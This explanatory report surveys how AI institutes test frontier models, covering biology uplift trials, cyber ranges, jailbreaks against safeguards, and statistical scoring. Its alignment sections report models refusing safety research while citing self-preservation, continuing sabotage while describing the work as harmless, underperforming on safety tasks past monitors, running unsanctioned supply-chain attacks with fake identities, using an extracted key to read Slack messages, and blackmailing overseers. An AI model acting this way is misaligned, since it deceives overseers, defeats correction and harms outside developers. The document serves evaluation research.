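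*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and the goal of each task, but no instructions. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The people who judged success did not know which group a participant was in.

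The researchers chose in advance to measure mainly how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them.

The trial by Hong and colleagues had too few successes to detect anything but a very large effect, so it doesn't prove that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

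The detailed results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also finished about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A further analysis, which they planned only after seeing the results, combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

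The participants' conversations with the models suggest why the benefit was not larger. People could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often analysed genetic sequences incorrectly and recommended the wrong materials in a task that required both. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues also found no clear sign that heavier users of AI did better at growing cells, which is a reason to be careful with AISI's finding that they did.

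*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, appears to show the opposite result. Novices tried to solve difficult biology problems on a computer. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, so that each served as their own comparison. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with or without AI. Answers from people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as answers from people without it. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

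A group of ten people is small, a few participants found some of the questions online, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But these design flaws are unlikely to entirely explain such a large effect. Newer AI can't explain the gap between the two studies either, since both used leading models from around mid-2025.

The most likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues scored answers, while the laboratory trial scored what people managed to make. Together, the studies suggest that 2025 models had removed much of the knowledge barrier for novices but rather less of the practical one.

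In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often did better than novices using them. A test of the model alone may therefore overstate how much the model would help an inexperienced person today. But this gap could close as people learn to use the models better, even if the models don't change.

Researchers have not yet settled on a way to run these studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run them and found difficulties at every stage, from design to interpretation. One difficulty is that AI changes faster than researchers can finish a trial. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection for the computer-based study, and the researchers added it to the models available to participants. Paskov and colleagues describe remedies such as version-tracking evaluation systems and shared libraries of standard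 tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines that draw on practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced CAISSI's draft guidance on measuring uplift, SP 2400-801, which has a similar aim. Shared practices would help readers tell whether two studies disagree about AI or only measured different things, as seems to have happened in biology.

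### From success on a test to danger in the world

AISI's ranges are easier targets than most large companies. They have no defenders watching the network and little of the software that normally detects or blocks an intruder. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. Setting off alarms also doesn't lower the model's score. On a defended network, someone who notices an intruder at the fifth step can shut off the machine and prevent the remaining 27 steps.

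AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

I doubt that this should reassure the owner of a small business. Plenty of real networks are weakly defended, and an attacker who tries many of them needs only a few to be vulnerable.

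The limits of the range can also make a model look weaker than it would be in practice. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on Cooling Tower, for example, but in a real attack a human attacker could step in when the model gets stuck.

There is also some evidence from a real system. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute described how its engineers had used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. For less than £150, one model found a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. So the skill of chaining weaknesses together, which ranges are built to test, carries over to at least one network that wasn't built as a test. But the Institute had invited the search, and the result doesn't show that a model could carry out the attack while defenders were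 trying to stop it.

To test that, AISI is adding active defences to its ranges and plans to include monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. It needs these for measurement as well as realism, because once several models can take over an undefended network, AISI can no longer use that test to tell them apart.

The same caution applies to the biology laboratory trial, whose conditions were in some ways easier than an attacker would face and in other ways harder. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But they were beginners who worked alone for eight weeks, and a small group with some training and a year to spare might get much more out of the same models. Those models also date from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't measure how much the models of late 2026 would help.

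## How safeguards and model behaviour are tested

The novices in the biology trial used models without the usual filters, because the researchers wanted to know how much the models could help. A criminal would normally have to get past those filters, so governments also test how hard that is. A model might also do something harmful that nobody asked for, and testing for that takes a different kind of experiment.

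### Breaking into a protected model

Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, filter conversations, ban malicious users and sometimes pay outsiders to report weaknesses. In a safeguard test, AISI staff act as attackers, trying to get the model to give answers that the company's policy forbids.

Companies often give these testers a version of the model without safeguards, which is useful for comparison. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests. It counted a jailbreak as strong if it reliably drew out forbidden information that was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide.

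This standard is demanding but sensible. Someone planning a biological attack would have many questions over many weeks, so a jailbreak that works once, on one question, would be of little use. A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse, so that the attacker gets past the refusal but receives bad advice.

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Because whether a model could be broken no longer distinguished strong defences from weak ones, AISI compared models by how long an expert needed to break them. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one leading model. Breaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new attack, about 40 times the effort.

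This comparison covers two models and one subject, biological misuse, which companies defend more heavily than almost anything else. It shows what a company can achieve when it tries, not how far the whole industry has come. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent models. AISI often found safeguards outside biology much easier to break, and models answered some forbidden requests without any jailbreak.

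AISI attributes these differences mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences. More capable models were not noticeably better protected. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

Expert hours are an imperfect measure because they depend on the experts and their tools. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) automated technique of February 2026 might greatly reduce the human effort needed for a search that took an expert seven hours in 2025. Hours also don't measure harm. AISI points out that a model may comply with a dangerous request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice couldn't use.

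Developers often count attempts instead. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model facing *n* attacks passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so passing gets harder as *n* grows. Another OpenAI test uses a fixed set of attack prompts, which can make a new model look better than it is. Automated attackers had produced these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models unsurprisingly did worse. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training.

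### Why a failed attack proves little

When testers break a safeguard, they can give the jailbreak to the company, which can reproduce it. One successful jailbreak disproves the claim that the safeguard holds, but if testers find none, that shows only that this group did not find a jailbreak with the access and time they had.

Even many failed attacks are limited evidence that a safeguard will hold. The number of possible attacks is practically unlimited, and the ones a team thinks of are not a random sample. The team therefore can't use a hundred failed attempts to calculate how likely the next attacker is to fail. Real attackers can also wait for someone to invent a better method, and once one person finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it. If AISI's expert had given up on the later model after six hours, the result would have been "no universal jailbreak found".

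A report that testers found no jailbreak is close to worthless unless readers also know how skilled the testers were, what access they had and how long they spent. For example, it would be informative if a team that could see the filters' scores found nothing in 200 hours.

Even if testers break a safeguard, the same attack may not work on the public product, because the developer may fix the weakness before release. AISI does not expect safeguards to stop all misuse. It values them mainly because they create a delay between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when it becomes cheap and widely available to criminals.

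### Giving a model the chance to misbehave

To learn whether a model misbehaves unprompted, testers have to give it an opportunity to do so. AISI has concentrated on a risk inside AI companies. Developers increasingly use models for research, including research on keeping later models safe. A model that secretly did this safety research badly could weaken the controls on those later models.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes how the institute builds such a test. The model being tested receives instructions saying that it is a research assistant inside a frontier AI company. A second model, the evaluator, writes the user's messages and makes up the output of every command. The test runs on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. AISI found that Petri's scenes were often unconvincing, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake outputs.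 It therefore studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, communicates with Anthropic's servers, and rebuilt Claude Code's tools inside the simulation.

AISI varies four features of each scenario:

- the purpose of the research, which might be to make a model less inclined to protect itself or merely to improve its mathematics;
- the task, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor;
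- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one;
- whether the model works alone or with a user.

Varying these features helps testers interpret a model's behaviour. For example, if a model did poor work only on research that would alter the model itself, incompetence would be an unlikely explanation.

An AI grader then reads the transcript, with notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in that scenario, and people review the cases it flags. In the 2025 tests, every flagged case that the reviewers checked was a false alarm, usually because the model had given a reasonable justification for a second-best choice. But reviewing flagged cases can't reveal sabotage that the grader missed. Souly and colleagues had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune the grader on, so they couldn't reliably estimate how much it missed.

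The evaluator can rewind a conversation and try another approach, for instance after a refusal, so one run can have several endings. If the model refuses in one branch and complies in the next, whether the run counts as a refusal depends on which branches the researchers include.

### The research-sabotage results

In November 2025, AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reported no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in the first round of tests. Souly and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and found none.

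However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Some of their stated reasons were that a model's self-preservation could be worth keeping, or that an AI shouldn't take part in its own training. Sonnet 4.5 also refused once outside the tests, when AISI's researchers asked it to format the scenario descriptions for this study. An open refusal is a nuisance, but much less dangerous than sabotage, because the researchers know about it and can get the work done another way.

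In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* described a larger set of 297 scenarios, in which models worked without human intervention. AISI tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. None of them sabotaged research unprompted, and the two newest almost never refused to help.

AISI also added a harsher test. Another model writes part of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning behind it, and the researchers give this unfinished attempt to the tested model as the history of its task. Ideally, the tested model would point out the problem and correct it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 never did.

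In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued sabotage after a history that included reasoning about it, the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work to the user as harmless. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was between 5% and 8%, and AISI doesn't know what caused the difference.

The continuation results are less direct evidence of danger than unprompted sabotage would be, because the tested model takes over a plot it did not begin. They could still matter in a company where several models take over one another's work. The 65% figure is a good reason not to rely on a model's own account of what it has done.

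The unprompted tests found no sabotage in 297 scenarios, but they could easily have missed rare cases. In 2026, Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI. At that rate, running 297 scenarios once each would reveal no sabotage about 60% of the time (0.9983²⁹⁷). AISI urges caution about its results because it tried a limited range of situations and all the models could tell its scenarios from real use when asked. A model might also sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught.

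AISI's sabotage tests of Astra found no sabotage either. Then in November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model had underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. AISI's scenarios were designed to catch deliberately poor work on safety research, so the report is a reason to put less weight on AISI's result, although holding back isn't necessarily sabotage.

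### The GPT-6 Astra simulations

Astra did misbehave in a different set of tests. The AI Security Institute based these on real incidents in which models had pursued outside targets during cyber evaluations. One of those incidents occurred in the institute's own testing.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, describes tests that the institute ran before the model's release. Astra had to solve a difficult hacking challenge on which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so it could not harm any real system. AISI also turned off the filters that normally block such attacks to see what the model would attempt without them.

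In some runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects that were outside the scope of the challenge. It wrote malicious code for them, created fake identities to deceive their developers, and made legitimate contributions to build trust. OpenAI's system card reports such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly.

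Constantin (2026) gave a much higher figure in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The gap may come from a different mix of scenarios or way of counting. These rates apply to a situation that AISI designed to be tempting, so they don't show how often Astra would attack anyone in daily use.

AISI found that Astra made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own test had the opposite result. OpenAI took very hard hacking problems and planted a second copy of the answer in a part of the test system that the model was not supposed to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden part 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

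Both tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards and put a model stuck on a hacking problem within reach of something it should have left alone. Yet they ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders. A claim that one model is "better aligned" than another is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the situation.

### The objection that the scenarios are contrived

Critics doubt that behaviour in such a test reveals much about ordinary use, since few people will ever leave an AI agent alone with a nearly impossible hacking challenge and an open internet connection. They have made the same complaint about Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, in which models blackmailed the people overseeing them. The blogger nostalgebraist called its scenario "so wildly, intricately bizarre" that it was unclear what a real equivalent would be. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*,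 a personal essay by one of AISI's researchers, quotes this criticism and partly accepts it, but argues that even a bizarre scenario can disprove the claim that current training reliably prevents outrageous behaviour. Such a scenario can't show *why* the model misbehaved, which matters a great deal for predicting what the model will do elsewhere.

Researchers often begin with a scenario in which the model does not misbehave and alter it until it does. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that AISI's early versions typically produced no misbehaviour and that the researchers had to alter them in this way. This can mislead researchers about what causes misbehaviour as well as how often it occurs. Suppose they find a version in which a model threatened with replacement misbehaves, and then remove the threat. The misbehaviour will probably become rarer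 even if the threat had nothing to do with it, because they picked that version for its unusually high rate.

AISI responded by measuring how behaviour changes with the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could hide a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. The researchers then varied 12 features at random across 23 models and more than 600,000 runs. Six features, such as whether people would review the model's actions, were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals. The other six, such as the date, should have no bearing on those goals. When the researchers altered the environments to produce more misbehaviour, they tested the changes on random models and random combinations of features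 to reduce the selection problem.

They estimated the effect of each feature with a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

p is the probability of misbehaviour, b is a baseline, and each c is the effect of one feature F. The statistical model uses odds, p / (1 − p), because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%. An effect that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises a 2% rate to about 3% and a 50% rate to 60%.

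AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports effects of roughly that size for two strategic features: giving the model a goal, and implying that the people in the scenario wanted something else. Telling the model to consult people, or to avoid actions they would disapprove of, also had large effects. Together, strategic features explained about half of the changes in behaviour. AISI concluded that the misbehaviour in earlier one-off demonstrations was partly genuine misalignment.

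That conclusion seems a little stronger than the evidence supports. AISI notes that a different choice of features could have changed the half-and-half split. It also doesn't know why a conflict of goals has an effect. The model may be pursuing its own goal, or the conflict may only make the opportunity to misbehave more noticeable.

The same reasoning applies to the Astra results. The more explicit rule about internet access cut the odds of an attack by a factor of about 34, which suggests that unclear instructions were a large part of the problem. But in a subset of runs that AISI examined, Astra's reasoning always covered what was in scope, and it often went ahead anyway. According to OpenAI's account of the tests, Astra often asked the user for permission but sometimes proceeded after receiving only automated messages. An employee who did that would be partly responsible, even if the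 instructions were unclear.

AISI has also tried to make its scenarios more realistic. Souly and colleagues took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, ran the same tasks through the simulation, and asked models which of two transcripts came from a test. The most accurate model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulated surroundings were fairly convincing. Models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, largely because the work in them was so sensitive. Souly and colleagues argue that this may be partly unavoidable, and that it matters less if a model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use. This argument is reasonable, but nobody has shown that a model would be equally suspicious in both cases.

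The problem is more serious for the Astra simulations. Astra often reasoned that its environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. AISI said its evidence would be notably weaker if Astra had attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets weren't real, and began further experiments to find out whether this was the case.

None of this work measures how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Developers are better placed to estimate this because they have records of what people ask their models to do. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its own staff's coding work and had Astra redo the final step of each in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, while looking into duplicate notifications, Astra extracted a secret access key and used it to read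 Slack messages without asking. The count includes only cases the monitor caught, and as Kovacs reported, OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's quiet underperformance on safety work.

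## How effort, compute and statistics shape a score

OpenAI's count of Astra's misbehaviour depended partly on how well OpenAI's monitor could spot it. Similarly, a score on a capability test reflects both the model and the effort testers put into testing it.

### Drawing out a model's best performance

Elicitation means drawing out a trained model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, lists the main techniques. Testers can word the prompt so that the model plans ahead, give it tools, or have it produce several answers and pick the best one. They can also put the model inside a scaffold, or have several copies of it criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computing power.

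That is a large gain, and outsiders can get much of it without training anything. If attackers put more effort into elicitation than government testers, the government will underestimate the danger. But attackers differ in skill and money, so AISI also uses elicitation to model different kinds of attacker. A well-funded group could run several copies of a model together, while a lone criminal might only type questions into a chat window. A score from AISI's best efforts may be about right for what the group could do with the model, but much too high for the criminal.

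AISI wrote its protocol because elicitation methods were inconsistent and often didn't carry over from one model or task to another. The protocol is a checklist that tells researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep the test material separate from the material they use for tuning. They also have to report techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't waste time on them. Some of the work still relies on intuition, and AISI treats its advice on those parts as provisional.

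Too much tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each task whichever prompt is used. The best prompt will score about 63% on average, purely by luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) describes tuning on the data that produce the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

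The remedy is to divide the tasks into three separate sets: a handful for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that testers leave alone until the final run. These percentages are only a starting point. In a test with 50 tasks, they leave 10 to 15 for the final score, which makes it very imprecise. A government with only a few dozen realistic tasks therefore has to choose between tuning thoroughly and measuring precisely.

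Elicitation also makes it harder to compare models fairly. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, so giving both the same prompt can understate what the second can do. The network recommends always scoring answers the same way, but letting prompts differ when the aim is to find each model's limits.

### How much compute the tester allows

Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. Testers usually measure it in tokens and set a cap, partly to control costs. Until late 2025 the cap rarely made much difference in cyber tests, because models got stuck early and extra tokens mostly just raised costs.

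In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers typically allowed. AISI and the security company Irregular had each rerun some of their private cyber tests with much larger token budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

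Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is about 4.6 doublings of the smaller one, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If a developer had set its danger threshold at 20%, the model would fall below it with 2 million tokens but might exceed it with 50 million.

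AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, found an even larger effect on time horizons. For the best models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the 80% time horizon on AISI's narrow cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since no task in the suite is that long, but the increase is too large to dismiss for that reason.

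The cap has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task with the time a skilled person would need, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Tokens rose with human time raised to a power of between about 0.7 and 1, so a task twice as long needed between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished the 20-hour range, The Last Ones, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

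Because newer models gain more from extra tokens, the token cap also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If a trend in which time horizons doubled every 4.7 months were that much steeper, for example, they would double about every 2.9 months. A forecast based on the lower cap could be badly wrong within a year, even if every measurement behind it was accurate.

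### Where extra compute helps

These results come mostly from cyber tests, and extra compute helps much less in some other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks. On most of them, the models had far more tokens than usual, along with a tool that summarised earlier work when it became too long. The table shows the models' average gain beyond the largest budget that published tests typically allow, in percentage points (for HealthBench, points on its own scale).

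| Benchmark | Usual maximum, in tokens | Budget in this study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
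| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in mathematics and on the expert questions varied a lot between models, and the mathematics result rests on only 12 problems. AISI reported in its summary that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. This is compatible with the table, because some published tests already allow much more than 1 million tokens. But the 25% figure makes software tests in general look more limited by compute than the ones with the largest token budgets are. TerminalBench scores were also still climbing at 10 million tokens, and the gain in the table is small partly because the token budget rose by little more than a third.

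AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack. If so, it should help less with laboratory advice, since a model can't run the experiment to check the advice. The HealthBench results fit this explanation, but one medical benchmark is weak evidence about biology.

McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one version, they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The higher figure is a fair guide to hacking, where an attacker finds out from the target whether an attack has worked, but a poor guide to questions whose answers the user cannot check.

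Even without feedback, a model got credit if any of its answers was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

A note by METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is fine if the budget was reasonable and extra spending barely changes the score. If extra spending raises the score a lot, the measure has to account for spending. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the point beyond which more compute no longer enables a model to complete new tasks.

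For cyber tests that point may be a long way off. All ten models that AISI had run on its hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower limits on what they can do. On the ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that none of seven models released up to February 2026 levelled off. Mythos Preview later levelled off on The Last Ones, but only once it was completing most of the steps.

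Irregular proposes another measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. It is high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to runs that are already hopeless. An economical attacker would spend the amount at which the cost per success is lowest, but a state determined to get into a particular network would probably spend much more.

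Most governments could probably afford to test models with large token budgets. At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks at the same cap, which would cost a little over $5,000 at $10 a run. Prices vary between models, however, and long runs take up scarce time before a release.

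The same study found that a statistical fit to just 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, was enough to distinguish successive generations of models. An institute could use this shortcut to get an early warning that a new model is much stronger than the last. It can't replace the long runs, because the study also found it hard to predict which new tasks a model would be able to solve.

### When an AI model does the grading

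A program can check whether a model has found a hidden string, but judging a page of laboratory instructions takes an expert or another AI model. Testers often use an AI model because experts can't grade thousands of answers in a few days. They usually give it a rubric that describes what an answer must contain for each score.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, list several known weaknesses of AI graders, including sensitivity to the wording of their instructions and a tendency to score long answers higher. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds that a grader may favour answers from its own family of models. These biases are more serious than random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many answers. If each new model writes longer answers than the one before, and the grader is biased towards length, scores will rise with each model even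 when the content is no better.

McFadyen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, to grade OpenAI and Anthropic models on two of their benchmarks. Any bias toward OpenAI models in the grading could have distorted a ranking of the two companies, but it would matter much less for the gains in the table, which compare each model with itself.

One way to check a grader is to alter the answers it marks. *Judge Reliability Harness* describes software that Dev and colleagues built to do this. It rewords some answers without changing their meaning, which should leave the score the same, and changes the meaning of others, which should change the score. This shows whether a grader is consistent and responds to content, but a grader could pass both tests and still score every answer too high.

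To detect that, people have to grade some of the answers themselves, and the international network recommends grading a representative sample. It also suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of human grades to correct a large number of AI grades. Suppose an AI grader passes 70% of 1,000 answers. Experts and the AI then both grade another 100 answers, of which the experts pass 62 and the AI passes 72. The AI's pass rate on this sample was 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 1,000 is 60%.

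The correction also gives a more realistic margin of error. Treating the AI's grades as correct would give a 95% interval of about 67% to 73%, which is narrow but probably wrong. If the AI and the experts disagreed on 14 of the 100 answers, the corrected interval would be about 52% to 68%. That is still narrower than the interval from the experts' 100 grades alone, so the AI grader has saved some work. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that running statistics directly on an AI grader's raw scores is still common.

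Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose studying the grader and the tested model together. They fit one statistical model in which a score can depend on the tested model's quality and on other factors, such as who graded the answer and what type of answer it was. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* presents this as a way to learn how reliable a grader is while answering the question that the test was for. The estimate can account only for the biases that the researchers thought to include.

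### What ten attempts can show

Even with a good grader and a generous budget, a handful of attempts leaves a lot of room for luck. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A common way to work out which true success rates are compatible with such a result is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. A model that takes over the network one time in nine and a model that does so more than half the time could both have produced this result. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would be 22% to 40%, so ten times as many attempts narrow it by a factor of less than three.

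A model that fails every attempt at a task may still be capable of it. If the true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. This stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%, so a model that failed all ten attempts might still succeed a quarter of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need 299 consecutive failures. Most published cyber-range results come from far fewer attempts.

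These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is reasonable for repeated runs on one range but wrong for a benchmark where a model tries each of many tasks several times. A model that has solved a task once will probably solve it again, so a second success adds little information.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same task. If ρ is 0, attempts on the same task are no more alike than attempts on different tasks, and if ρ is 1, every attempt at a task gives the same result. With 50 tasks, 10 attempts at each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 500 attempts provide only as much information as about 91 independent ones. For a model that scores 50%, the margin of error is then about ±10 points, compared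 with ±4 for 500 independent attempts.

Running each task more times hardly improves precision. With 50 tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, no number of repeats can provide more information than 100 independent runs would. Five runs per task are already equivalent to 83. Spreading 500 runs over 250 tasks, with two runs each, would be equivalent to 333. An institute that wants a more precise score should therefore usually write more tasks, although good tasks take specialists far longer to produce than extra runs take a computer.

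### This benchmark, or tasks like these

The design effect matters if the 50 tasks are a sample of something larger, such as all the tasks that an intruder might face. Much of the uncertainty disappears for someone who cares only about those 50. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider class of questions that the set represents.

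In the example with 50 tasks, the margin of error is about ±3 points for benchmark accuracy and about ±10 for generalized accuracy. Treating all 500 runs as independent gives ±4, which is wrong for both. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three well-known benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A government could then correctly say that one model did better on the test, but still lack good evidence that it would do better on similar problems.

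Governments nearly always want to know how a model would perform on the wider class of tasks, because real attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks on AISI's list. But statistical methods can generalize a result only to tasks that resemble those in the test. If an institute's tasks all involve undefended networks, generalized accuracy estimates how well the model would perform against other undefended networks.

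Keller and colleagues also separate two reasons why a model might score below 100%. It might answer the same question inconsistently, or it might do better on some questions than on others. Their 22 models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each question about tables than on each question about arguments, and their performance varied more from one table question to the next.

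The distinction matters when an attacker can try again. A model that always solves the same 83% of tasks and always fails the rest has the same average score as a model with an 83% chance of solving each task. But after four tries at each task, the first model has still solved 83% of them, while the second has solved about 99.9% (1 − 0.17⁴).

### Combining evidence across tasks

Keller and colleagues made these estimates with a hierarchical model, a statistical model that accounts for how the data are grouped. Here, attempts are grouped by task, and tasks by subject, such as cryptography or web security. AISI's tool for this kind of modelling is HiBayES, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) designed partly for tests with fewer than 20 results, where standard methods that assume plenty of data become unreliable.

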